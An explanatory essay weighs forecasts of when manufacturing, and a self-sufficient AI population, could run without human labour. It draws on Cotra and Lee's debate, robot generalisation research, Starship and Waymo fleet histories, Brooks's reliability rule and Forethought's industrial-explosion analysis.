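# Robot generalisation and repair costs as limits on how soon manufacturing can run without people

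## What a factory without people would need from its robots

Autonomous manufacturing is production that needs no human labour, physical or mental, even to maintain the machines and build new ones. Nobody has built such a system, and forecasters disagree widely about when anyone will. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, includes two forecasts near opposite ends of the range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks the most demanding version is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

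### Unattended shifts and self-sufficient AI

Lights-out production, in which a factory runs for hours with nobody on the floor, has existed for decades. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers, announced in 2001 that it worked this way, with robots building robots. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives one estimate of its output, 50 robots in 24 hours, but calls plants with end-to-end automation the exception. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* says the company's machining shops can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends.

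FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how one of these shops runs unattended. The plant has 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A magnetic or vacuum hand picks raw workpieces out of a disordered pile, and driverless carts carry them from one process to the next. Small stoppages are the main problem, because a single part that a camera fails to find could halt a cell until morning, so the system repeats the failed step and carries on.

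Plants that run unattended overnight or at weekends still employ people at other hours and in other jobs, such as changing the set-up for new products and repairing what broke overnight. Zitz (2026), in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, argues that automation moves demand from machine operators to skilled technicians and trainers. An unattended weekend shows that the machines can run for two days without help, but autonomous manufacturing requires them to keep running indefinitely, through every worn tool, failed motor and design change.

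Cotra coined the term "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, for a population of AI systems, with all its supporting physical infrastructure, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A car industry could run without human labour while people still made its computer chips and maintained the power grid. A self-sufficient AI population would have to maintain its own power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn the quartz into chips, build more robots, and find substitutes when a material ran short. Cotra's test also concerns what machines actually do, not just what they could do. If people still ran the power stations when they died, the AI population might not survive, even if AI systems were able to run them.

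In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring how close a sector is to running without people by how much its output would fall if all human workers left for good. In every major sector today, she writes, output would fall by 100%, however much machinery stayed behind. She calls the point at which the loss first drops below 100% "adequacy". Machines at that point could barely keep production going alone, and would be far less productive than they are with people.

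### One elbow joint, from ore to repair

Lee gives the example of a robot that would be uneconomic because it works for a week and then has to go back to the factory with a worn-out elbow motor. Tracing how that elbow is made gives a fair idea of how much human work an autonomous system would have to replace. The joint contains an electric motor, a gearbox, bearings, a position sensor and a metal housing. These need copper for the windings, iron for the steel shaft and gears, often aluminium for the housing, and usually rare-earth metals for the magnets.

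At the mines, people drill, blast, drive or supervise the trucks, and replace worn crusher parts. Lee argues that even if machines did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would still have to be there for the remaining 1%. At the smelter, workers tend the furnaces, sample the metal and renew the heat-resistant lining. Other people load, operate and unload the trucks and ships that travel between these sites.

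Once the metal reaches a modern parts factory, there is much less for people to do. FANUC's robots cast motor parts, unload them and trim off the rough edges. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant for motor shafts and flanges, where the company has automated every step from material supply through machining, cleaning and inspection to shipping. Machines even change the jaws that grip the workpiece in the lathe. This is the company's own account, and the same page describes better ventilation to protect the people inside, so the plant evidently still has people in it.

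Inspection and assembly are more of a mix of automated and manual work. At Tsukuba, FANUC feeds parts to a measuring machine automatically, but it says some processes, including visual inspection and screw inspection, are still hard to automate. Robots do much of its motor assembly, but in its machine-tool plants, workers and collaborative robots (designed to share a workspace with people) still work side by side to assemble spindles and heavy units. A finished robot goes through an automatic test run, and a technician at the customer's site then bolts it down, connects the cables and calibrates it.

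When the elbow of a robot arm starts to drift, the cause might be worn gear teeth, a failing bearing, a chafed cable or a faulty sensor, and several of these produce the same symptom. A technician listens, measures, opens the arm, swaps a part and tests the result. The next fault may need different tools and a different order of work. Every crusher, furnace and lathe further up the supply chain needs similarly varied repairs and its own supply of spare parts. Counting only the labour of machining a motor shaft would miss nearly all of this.

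### New objects, new places, new tasks

Most industrial robots follow a script for one job in a controlled setting. In a review of what robots can do, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. People still do the varied work around these machines. A robot could take over that work only if it could generalise to some degree, meaning succeed with objects, places or tasks that were absent from its training.

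For a robot that has learned to lift one model of elbow housing from a pallet and set it in a lathe, a larger housing with a different flange is a new object. Another plant, where the bench stands ten centimetres higher and daylight comes in from the side, is a new place, even if the housing is the same. Opening a failed elbow and replacing the bearing is a new task.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies such changes more exactly, by whether they alter the camera image, the wording of the instruction, or the movement that an expert would make. One change can alter several of these, and the paper divides the possibilities into 22 finer categories. Daylight alters the image but not the correct movement, so the robot only has to recognise the housing. A higher bench alters both. A film of oil on the housing may hardly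 show in the image, yet the robot has to grip harder.

A good result on one kind of change is therefore weak evidence of how a robot will handle the others. A robot might pick up a hundred unfamiliar housings, all with much the same grasp, and still lack the movement needed to ease a bearing off a shaft. Another might have learned ten repair tasks in one laboratory and fail at all of them when somebody moves the camera. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning about a task is wasted if the part that controls the robot cannot carry out the behaviour the model selects. Models can also fail to understand the task. Gao and colleagues found that openly available models often struggled with changes in the instruction, although their developers had built them on language data from the whole internet.

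### From camera images to movement

A robot foundation model is a control model that developers train on data from many tasks, hoping it will handle more variety than a script can. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence.

π0.7 starts from a vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from huge numbers of images and texts how pictures and words go together. This model has about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The developers attach a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", which outputs movements. They then train the system largely on recordings of robots at work. For each moment, a recording contains the camera images and joint positions (o), the instruction and other context (C), and the movements that followed (a). Training adjusts the parameters to raise the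 average of log π(a | o, C), where π(a | o, C) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded movements. The model thus learns to produce the movements that went with similar images and words.

While the robot is working, its computer repeats a short loop. It takes images from up to four cameras, the current joint positions, and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler". The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in five rounds to produce a chunk of 50 small commands. A simple controller drives each joint towards the commanded position, pushing harder the further away the joint is. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on fresh images. Most of the robots in the study take 50 commands a second, so the plan changes two or three times a second. For longer jobs, a second model can break a request like "clean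 the kitchen" into steps, and an image generator can supply a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

This loop does not guarantee that the robot will move sensibly in a situation unlike the recordings. Developers usually address this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on one task. A person performs the task many times by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), and the developers train the model on those recordings. Sometimes they also let the robot practise and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Fine-tuning does not always need much data. Epoch AI notes that Physical Intelligence reported using under nine hours of task-specific data for most of a set of difficult manipulation tasks, but adds that developers still need fine-tuning to get the best performance on the harder jobs it reviewed.

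Ai and colleagues also tried coaching, in which a person talked the robot through loading an air fryer one step at a time. The developers used such sessions to train the model that issues the step-by-step instructions, without any new teleoperation. A large language model can also direct the robot by choosing among learned skills or writing control code, which *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes as a practical option in simulation.

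Whether a robot is worth preparing for a task depends on how often the task comes up. Nine hours of demonstrations is little for a job that a robot will repeat a million times, but a lot for a fault that appears once in five years. A factory without people would also have nobody to give the demonstrations. Claims that a robot did a task without preparation call for some caution, because training sets have become so large. Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot always tell which tasks were absent from their model's training data.

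### Measures of wear and growth

A robot that can do a job must also keep doing it. Six terms describe how well a stock of machines holds up and how fast it can grow. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | Average working hours between breakdowns that need a repair | 100 robots work 1,000 hours each and break down 200 times in all: 500 hours |
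| Availability | Time between failures divided by that time plus repair time | 500 hours of work, then 20 hours of repair: 500 ÷ 520, or 96% |
| Working life | Hours a robot works before its owner must replace it whole | 20,000 hours, or four years at 5,000 hours a year |
| Depreciation | Fraction of a stock of machines, by value, lost each year to wear, ageing or obsolescence | Machines worth $100 million lose $15 million in a year: 15% |
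| Doubling time | Time in which the stock of robots, or of all productive machinery, doubles | 1,000 robots become 2,000 in three years: three years |
| Closure | Share of its own parts and upkeep that a production system can supply for itself | A system makes $80 of every $100 of parts and repairs it needs: 80% |

Time between failures is easy to confuse with working life, but the robot in the table breaks down about 40 times before its owner scraps it. Availability can also mislead, because a robot that is available most of the time may still need frequent repairs. Suppose that Lee's robot works around the clock for a week, 168 hours, and then spends a week at the factory. Its availability is 50%. If somebody on site can change the elbow motor in four hours, availability rises to 98%, but the robot now needs about 51 new motors a year.

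Closure is a property of a whole industry rather than of any single robot. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated industry might grow, says that individual robots probably won't copy themselves, but a set of factories full of different machines, each making parts for other machines, might do so together. A system that makes everything except its own bearings has high closure, but it still stops growing when its stock of bearings runs out. Forethought puts the most recent doubling of the world's robots at six years, or about 12% growth a year, which can be compared with any forecast of rapid growth.

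Wear slows growth because a machine that replaces a worn-out one adds nothing to the total. It also makes generalisation more important, since repair tasks vary more than any other factory work. Most of the disagreement about when factories could run without people is therefore about whether robots can do tasks nobody has prepared them for, and whether their owners or other machines can keep them working cheaply enough.

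## The case that it will take decades

In his conversation with Cotra, Lee gives a median of about 50 years until AI systems can manage without people, and a 10–20% chance that they never will. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Subtracting that from his median leaves very roughly 30 or 40 years before the first such robot exists, so his forecast depends more on how far off that robot is than on how slowly factories would copy it.

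Lee thinks an AI could be intelligent enough to run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He guesses that the AI would need tens of millions of people.

### From a prototype to a workforce

Lee accepts that robots with arms and legs can already dance, since large movements are mostly a matter of physics. Picking up something fragile is harder because the robot has to apply just the right force, and no robot on sale can match the human hand's many touch sensors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has also stressed this difficulty.

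Upkeep worries Lee at least as much. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body works for 10 to 30 years in all sorts of conditions, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee suspects that machines made of steel and plastic may never match this. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. This is the closest he comes to explaining the 10–20% chance he gives that it will never happen. Even so, he thinks that clever enough AI would probably find a way, perhaps after decades of work on a different kind of technology.

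Robot hands, at least, may be getting more durable. In *Robots won’t do chores, with OpenMind CEO Jan Liphardt*, Liphardt, who runs the robotics company, told Koetsier that hands had only this year reached thousands of hours between failures, up from dozens. That is one executive's remark about one part of the body, but it describes a big improvement in the quantity Lee cares about.

Lee doubts that many businesses would buy humanoid robots even if they worked fairly well. For most tasks, a simpler machine can already do 90% of the work. It costs less, lasts longer, is easier to fix, and needs a person only to set a box of parts beside it. He expects firms to automate 95–99% of a job this way, hire someone for the rest, and then expand the operation. Robots and people would then remain complements, so more robots would create more work for people. Weak sales would also keep humanoids expensive,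 since manufacturers usually learn to make a product cheaply by making a lot of it.

Lee agrees that once production takes off, forecasters can predict falling manufacturing costs quite well, but he does not think they can predict reliability in the same way. He says that Waymo's self-driving car software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

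Lee's conclusion depends more on high repair costs than on poor dexterity. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would convince him that he was wrong. So it matters whether repair really held back the two products he offers as precedents.

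### Starship's delivery robots

About six years ago Lee went to George Mason University to see Starship's six-wheeled robots, which carry food along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't. He does not know exactly why, though he suspects some mix of the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, the labour of maintaining them, and thin margins.

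Starship's own account partly supports him. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, told Koetsier in *Here’s the biggest robot delivery company you’ve never heard of* that turning a prototype into a product took about ten years. In that time the company worked on handling rare traffic situations, coping with snow and darkness, reaching 99.9% reliability, and getting the cost below that of a human courier. Around 2018, engineers still had to calibrate the sensors every morning, which someone watching a delivery would not have seen. Heinla says the business could never have worked that way.

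Starship has since got rid of much of it. The robots live outdoors and charge automatically, Heinla says, and two maintenance sites serve the whole of Finland, including tens of cities where the company has no employees. Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza* gives figures for the growth of the fleet:

| | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 127 | 2,414 | 19 times as many |
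| Kilometres driven in the year | 116,000 | 5.2 million | 45 times as many |
| Kilometres per robot | about 910 | about 2,150 | 2.4 times as many |

Over the same period, the company says, human interventions per kilometre fell by seven-eighths. If so, interventions per robot fell by about 70%, but the company still needed more than five times as many in total, because its robots together drove so much further.

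Starship's fleet grew by about 52% a year, which is fast for a product that disappointed Lee. At that rate, it would still take about another 25 years to reach 100 million robots, so Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for scaling up humanoids looks optimistic.

Heinla now claims that Starship has solved every problem. He does not see demand as an obstacle either. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of another interview with him, a founder of a major delivery app told him that the app would use robots for billions of deliveries if they worked and cost less than people. Starship still has to keep proving that they do cost less. Starship Technologies (2026) puts the saving at $3–4 per delivery, though the company has not quite reached its target cost of less than £1 per delivery. In the same announcement, it said it was leaving American campuses, where Lee first saw its robots, and redeploying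 1,200 machines, presumably because it expects them to earn more carrying groceries and hot food.

Repair is part of that cost. Sacra's *Maintenance Costs Scale With BOM* summarises an interview with Starship's rival Coco Robotics, which finds that maintenance costs rise in proportion to the price of the robot's parts. A humanoid has many more motors and sensors than a wheeled delivery robot, so if Coco's rule holds for humanoids, keeping repairs cheap will be much harder than it was for Starship.

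Public permission has also affected how widely delivery robots can operate. *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026) reports that Starship lobbied British ministers over the use of pavements, which suggests that the company saw the rules as a limit on its growth there. Local launches can also stall. Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial* (2026) reports that Starship paused its service in Sheffield when a pilot with Uber Eats ended, and that it would review the results before deciding whether to return.

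So upkeep slowed Starship in its early years, and it is now one of several costs in a business with low prices. The company has also had little money to grow with. wallstreet-online's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel* put its total funding at just over €280 million in January 2026, and reported a plan to go from about 2,700 robots to 12,000 by 2027. By June the company had a little over 3,000. The main reason to be careful with the comparison is that investors would probably spend far more on a robot that could replace factory workers.

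### Waymo's cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has had no such shortage. In *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, Ramirez lists $16 billion of new equity and a $5 billion loan in 2026 alone. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. Seventeen years later, the fleet has about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. Ramirez describes a plan, attributed to unnamed people familiar with it, to reach 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, which would require the fleet to double about every six months.

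Lee himself calls self-driving cars more of a software story, and their history supports this. The early cars drove perhaps a thousand miles in their first year of development, Heinla recalls, but commercial roll-out began more than a decade later.

More recently, permission and safety have set much of the pace. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What's Next* (2025) that launch dates would depend on local regulatory readiness. The company could start right away in some cities, while Washington would need more groundwork. She also said that Waymo would slow its expansion if its safety record began to slip, and promised public rides on highways by the end of 2025. Brooks notes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that the company backed off from freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents.

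The cars also need a lot of human help. Brooks counts three crews: customer agents passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who go out to shut a door left open. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* adds the depot staff who charge and maintain the cars. Stumpf also points out, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, that buying cars is only part of expanding the service.

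Demand for Waymo's driverless rides looks healthy, but the company uses its cars inefficiently. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, the most in any month. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Since an empty car wears out much like a full one, the fare for each paid mile has to cover the wear from almost two miles of driving.

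Mechanical repair hardly figures in any of these explanations. Waymo gets its vehicles from manufacturers such as Hyundai and Geely, so it started with machines that the car industry had spent a century making durable and easy to service. Starship had to design its own machines and learn over several generations how to make them easier to repair. Humanoid makers have to do the same with a far more complicated machine.

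Waymo's record is good evidence for Lee's view that the last rare cases take years, but it is only weak evidence that repair is the obstacle, as he also argues. Industry may not face all of the delays that Waymo had in getting permission. A factory owner must follow workplace safety rules, but does not need to persuade each city in turn and can keep the public away from the robots. Mines and power lines are harder to fence off.

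### Ten years for each extra nine

Rodney Brooks, who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, expects slow progress because robots take a long time to become reliable. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, he argues that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each further nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another ten years. He explains that laboratory demonstrations make robots look more reliable than they are because graduate students help them through, while a customer's robot has to succeed on its 8,354th attempt without its designers present.

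On this rule, a skill first demonstrated in 2026 would work 99.9% of the time in 2036, 99.99% in 2046 and 99.999% in 2056. A robot that used the skill 1,000 times a day would fail about once a day in 2036, once every ten days in 2046 and once every 100 days in 2056. One failure a day might be acceptable in a factory with technicians on hand. In a factory without people, another machine would have to fix each failure, and that machine would sometimes fail too.

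Brooks bases the rule on almost five decades of experience rather than a set of measurements. Heinla's figure of a decade to reach 99.9% fits it well. Yet Starship, which dates from 2014, opened what Heinla calls its first commercial-quality service in Milton Keynes only four years later. Brooks has also been a little too pessimistic about Waymo. In mid-2026 he expected it to double from five cities to ten during the year, but by September it was in 15. A more basic objection is that the rule describes engineering by people at the usual pace, which could change if AI systems become much more intelligent within the decade, as Cotra expects.

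Brooks allows even longer for a technology to change a whole economy. He argues that electrification, commercial aviation and container shipping each needed more than 50 years of deployment at scale, and that hardware spreads more slowly than software, which itself typically takes 20 years or more. In an essay on humanoids, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect robots that can step into people's manual jobs within decades. Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher quoted in Deccan Herald, said he did not agree with the essay.

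### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even robots with good bodies would still have a great deal to learn. Lee thinks it quite possible that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. This is tacit knowledge, which workers pick up on the job and manuals leave out, and Lee expects to find it throughout the economy.

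Cotra has two replies. Automating a Taiwanese specialist's work would be profitable, so developers could train AI systems on this knowledge by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Alternatively, the systems might become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

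Lee questioned how profitable a chip factory without staff would be. It would save thousands of salaries, but he was not sure that it would make chips any faster. He supposed that most routine tasks in these factories are already automated, and that people are there largely because machines sometimes need fixing. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can readily supply. Lee agreed that extra factories would be profitable, but wondered whether they are so hard to build elsewhere because tacit knowledge is difficult to pass on.

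Lee's thought experiment removes the experts overnight, which is harsher than the situation Cotra has in mind. Companies would automate a working factory while the experts were still there to demonstrate, correct and answer questions. By the time a system met Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, it would already be running the factories, so nothing would need restarting. Lee allows for this possibility, and says the open question is how much of the information the AI systems would have.

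Trial and error is a weaker answer on its own. Each experiment in a chip factory uses up silicon and machine time, however quickly the AI thinks, and a system that had lost its human suppliers would have to learn before its spare parts ran out. Training on the experts' work avoids that deadline, but someone has to consider it worth the expense. The magazine's interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that there is less incentive to do this for many suppliers further up the chain than for chipmaking. A smelter worker who can tell when a furnace lining is about to fail may have knowledge just as hard to write down, and few companies would spend heavily to capture it. For such jobs, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can handle unfamiliar work.

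## The case that it could happen within ten years

Cotra expects robots trained on a very wide range of tasks to take over jobs like the smelter worker's. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI might become self-sufficient within five years, and was more likely than not to do so within ten. Her forecast assumes that companies will automate physical and software work at the same time, and that AI systems will become much more intelligent overall.

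### Better control for existing robots

In Cotra and Lee, Cotra says companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful. She leans towards blaming their software rather than their hardware. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Cars could always steer and brake, but developers needed many years to write software that did so at the right times.

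If control is the main limit, better AI would make today's robots useful, and factories could keep building more. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled their output every year, in ten years they would be making about 10 million a year and would have made about 20 million in total. Lee thinks an AI would need tens of millions of people to run a society, so the robots would reach the low end of his range if hardly any wore out.

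Cotra thinks intelligence could make up for a lot of missing hardware. In her predictions for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of the year. In the main path she described, AI systems would reach roughly the level of the best human experts in every field, then quickly work out how to run all the industry they needed with about 10,000 existing humanoids or other repurposed machines. But she told Lee that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies.

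The comparison with self-driving cars supports only half of Cotra's argument. Software held Waymo back, but its cars were already durable. Humanoids have no track record of durability, and Cotra acknowledges that roboticists still disagree about whether current hands have enough dexterity and sense of touch.

### Training on many tasks together

Cotra's second argument comes from the history of software. Programmers designed separate methods to automate arithmetic and chess. Later, AI models became able to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers had trained them on a very broad range of material. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

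Machines have been taking over particular physical tasks since the 1700s. Self-driving cars are more general than earlier factory robots because they handle a wide range of scenes, but they can still only drive. Mining, building power plants, maintaining robots and dealing with surprises involve far too many different tasks to automate one by one. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will learn many of these tasks together, and she is encouraged that developers now train robots by imitation and reinforcement learning. If she is right, sites such as smelters won't each need their own robot training programme.

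The obvious difficulty is that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather, whereas written records of mental work already exist in huge quantities, as Forethought points out. Cotra answers that AI systems will first automate AI research, and that the resulting systems will probably learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Her forecast for robots therefore depends heavily on her forecast for AI research.

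### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three successive thresholds. At adequacy, machines could barely keep a sector going without people. At parity, losing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than losing all the people would. People might still be better at many important subtasks, so losing them could still hurt the sector badly. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. Chess is already there, because a human partner uses resources without improving the computer's play.

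She applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories and their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her median dates for the two parity milestones. The other entries in the table follow the order she describes.

| Threshold | If all the people left | AI research | AI production |
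|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would fall, but not to zero | Within a couple of years, if not already | After research supremacy |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if the AI systems were lost | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Output would rise | Within about a year of parity | After production parity |

Production adequacy is very close to what Cotra means by self-sufficient AI. Adequacy has to come before production parity, so these dates imply that she expects it before mid-2032, well within her ten years.

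The Redwood Research post gives somewhat later medians: early 2031 for parity in AI research, and late 2034 for a broader version of production parity that also includes the ability to win wars. It also explains that the gap between two medians overstates the typical wait between the two events, because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median back. Cotra's medians are about two and a half years apart, so she probably expects a shorter wait than that once AI research reaches parity.

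In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under. He worries that some people are treating a 2027 arrival as the baseline rather than a possibility.

The step from research to production is harder to accept. Cotra thinks it would mainly require putting AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. Lee estimated that scaling up production alone would take 10 to 20 years.

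Cotra expects a faster roll-out. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary abilities. She argues that AI companies sell few heavily regulated products, are keen on new technology, and are already automating their own research as fast as they can. If their suppliers were slow, they could take over the suppliers' work. Earlier AI systems would also have automated much of the supply chain by then, so companies could bring in the latest ones quickly. Her argument is more convincing for chip designers than for mines and power stations, which need permits and years of construction whoever owns them.

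### People first, then autonomous factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also expect AI to automate mental work before physical work. Mental tasks are less varied, at least in important areas such as AI research, and avoid the practical problems of handling real objects. Once developers have trained a powerful AI system, they can run millions of copies straight away, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

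Until general-purpose robots are ready, AI could direct human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they worked. The system could also coordinate many workers on a complicated project, and use the recordings to find better ways to run a whole factory. People would still do the manual work, and they can already deal with an oily housing or a jammed conveyor. In principle this arrangement could spread quite quickly, although regulation and people's reluctance to adapt might slow it down.

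Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

- Workers could become about twice as productive. Studies suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms could become about three times as productive through better planning and organisation, since top firms are roughly three times as productive as the average.
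- The number of manual workers could double as people whose office jobs AI had taken moved into physical work.

If a factory makes 1,000 elbow joints a day, running it as well as a top firm would raise output to 3,000. Coaching its workers would double that to 6,000, and doubling the workforce would bring it to 12,000. Davidson and Hadshar round the twelvefold gain down to ten and say they are uncertain about each part of it.

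The total gain may be smaller than this. Some of the gains may overlap, since a top firm may be productive partly because it employs the best workers. It may also own better machines, and its rivals would not get those from an AI's advice. Doubling the workforce would not double output unless the factory also had enough machines and materials. But even a threefold gain would give companies much more capacity to build robots, though it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

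Davidson and Hadshar expect further demand for physical labour to fund the second stage, in which robots gradually replace people. AI systems would already be directing production, so robots could take over one job after another while people kept the work where they still had the greatest advantage. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because most equipment is designed for human workers. Later, engineers could redesign the robots and the equipment together. Once machines did all the work, including making more machines, factories could multiply without more workers. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doubling would take around a year.

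Lee also thinks AI could direct people well before robots could replace them, but disagrees mainly about how long the first stage would last. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say people might choose never to fully automate physical labour.

### An AI that can do every remote job

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives a more direct argument that robots would follow from progress in mental work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he claims that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation together require spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning. He argues that an AI with all these skills would need only a machine to control.

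Whether Binder's claim is right depends on which jobs count as remote. If teleoperation counts, since it is done from a distance, the claim is true almost by definition, and the difficult part is building an AI that meets the description. If only desk jobs count, the claim is much less certain, because an engineer can design a good gearbox without the manual skill needed to fit one.

Binder also argues that hardware is not what holds robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but because they could not see or think, they could only follow a fixed program. Machines have done much more under human control. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook,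 which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Engineers could also reduce the need for good robot hands by mounting tools directly on the arm.

These examples show that simple machines can do skilled work when they are controlled well. They are weaker evidence that the machines could do it cheaply, since remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, as Binder himself says. A manipulator in a nuclear plant also has people outside to repair it.

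Cotra, Binder, and Davidson and Hadshar share three premises. AI will learn to do mental work before it takes over physical work. The same progress will then let AI control machines that manufacturers can already build, or could soon develop, well enough to replace people. Competition between companies or countries will lead someone to build those machines in large numbers.

Only Cotra combines these premises with a forecast of ten years. Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He says current systems are not close to it, and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His estimate that an automated economy could double its output roughly every year applies only after AGI arrives. In estimating how fast robots could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar likewise assume that AI can already control robots as well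 as people control their own bodies. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could therefore accept both analyses and still think Cotra's forecast far too early.

### A route through biology

Cotra thinks AI might also become self-sufficient without a large population of ordinary robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop microscopic, partly biological machines. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines these machines copying themselves within hours, as bacteria do, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Repairing worn-out robots would then matter much less, because new copies could quickly replace old ones. Forethought also expects very small machines, but only after autonomous factories, while Cotra thinks they could come first. Bacteria are proof that copying this fast is possible at that size, but they are little guide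 to how long it would take to design a version that could support an AI population. Cotra still finds it hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, because she expects systems far more intelligent than the best human scientists to make discoveries much faster.

### What Cotra and Lee would watch for

Collier asked both of them what in the next two to three years might show whether the ten-year forecast was on track. For the robot route, Cotra wants graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers are making. She would also like to know why good hands do not exist yet. If somebody could build an excellent one for $100 million, the problem might be cost and lack of practice, which would be more encouraging than if nobody knew how to build one.

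On robot control, she mentions Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with slight disturbances in their surroundings. She expects this technology to improve meaningfully in the next couple of years, and would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if it stagnated completely. Lee would also watch the number of humanoids and what they can do, but he is particularly interested in their cost and how easy they are to repair.

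Production figures for humanoid robots are hard to interpret at the moment. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that output is growing quickly, but from a tiny base, and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Epoch AI still treats the trend as some evidence, because humanoid output is growing faster than output of many other products did at a similar stage. Sales to factories that use the robots for paid work would be stronger evidence.

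Cotra would also like someone to map how AI systems are made and powered, including how automated TSMC and power production already are. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would track how fast that number falls. If the supply chain did not become more automated, she would conclude that progress was slower than she expected.

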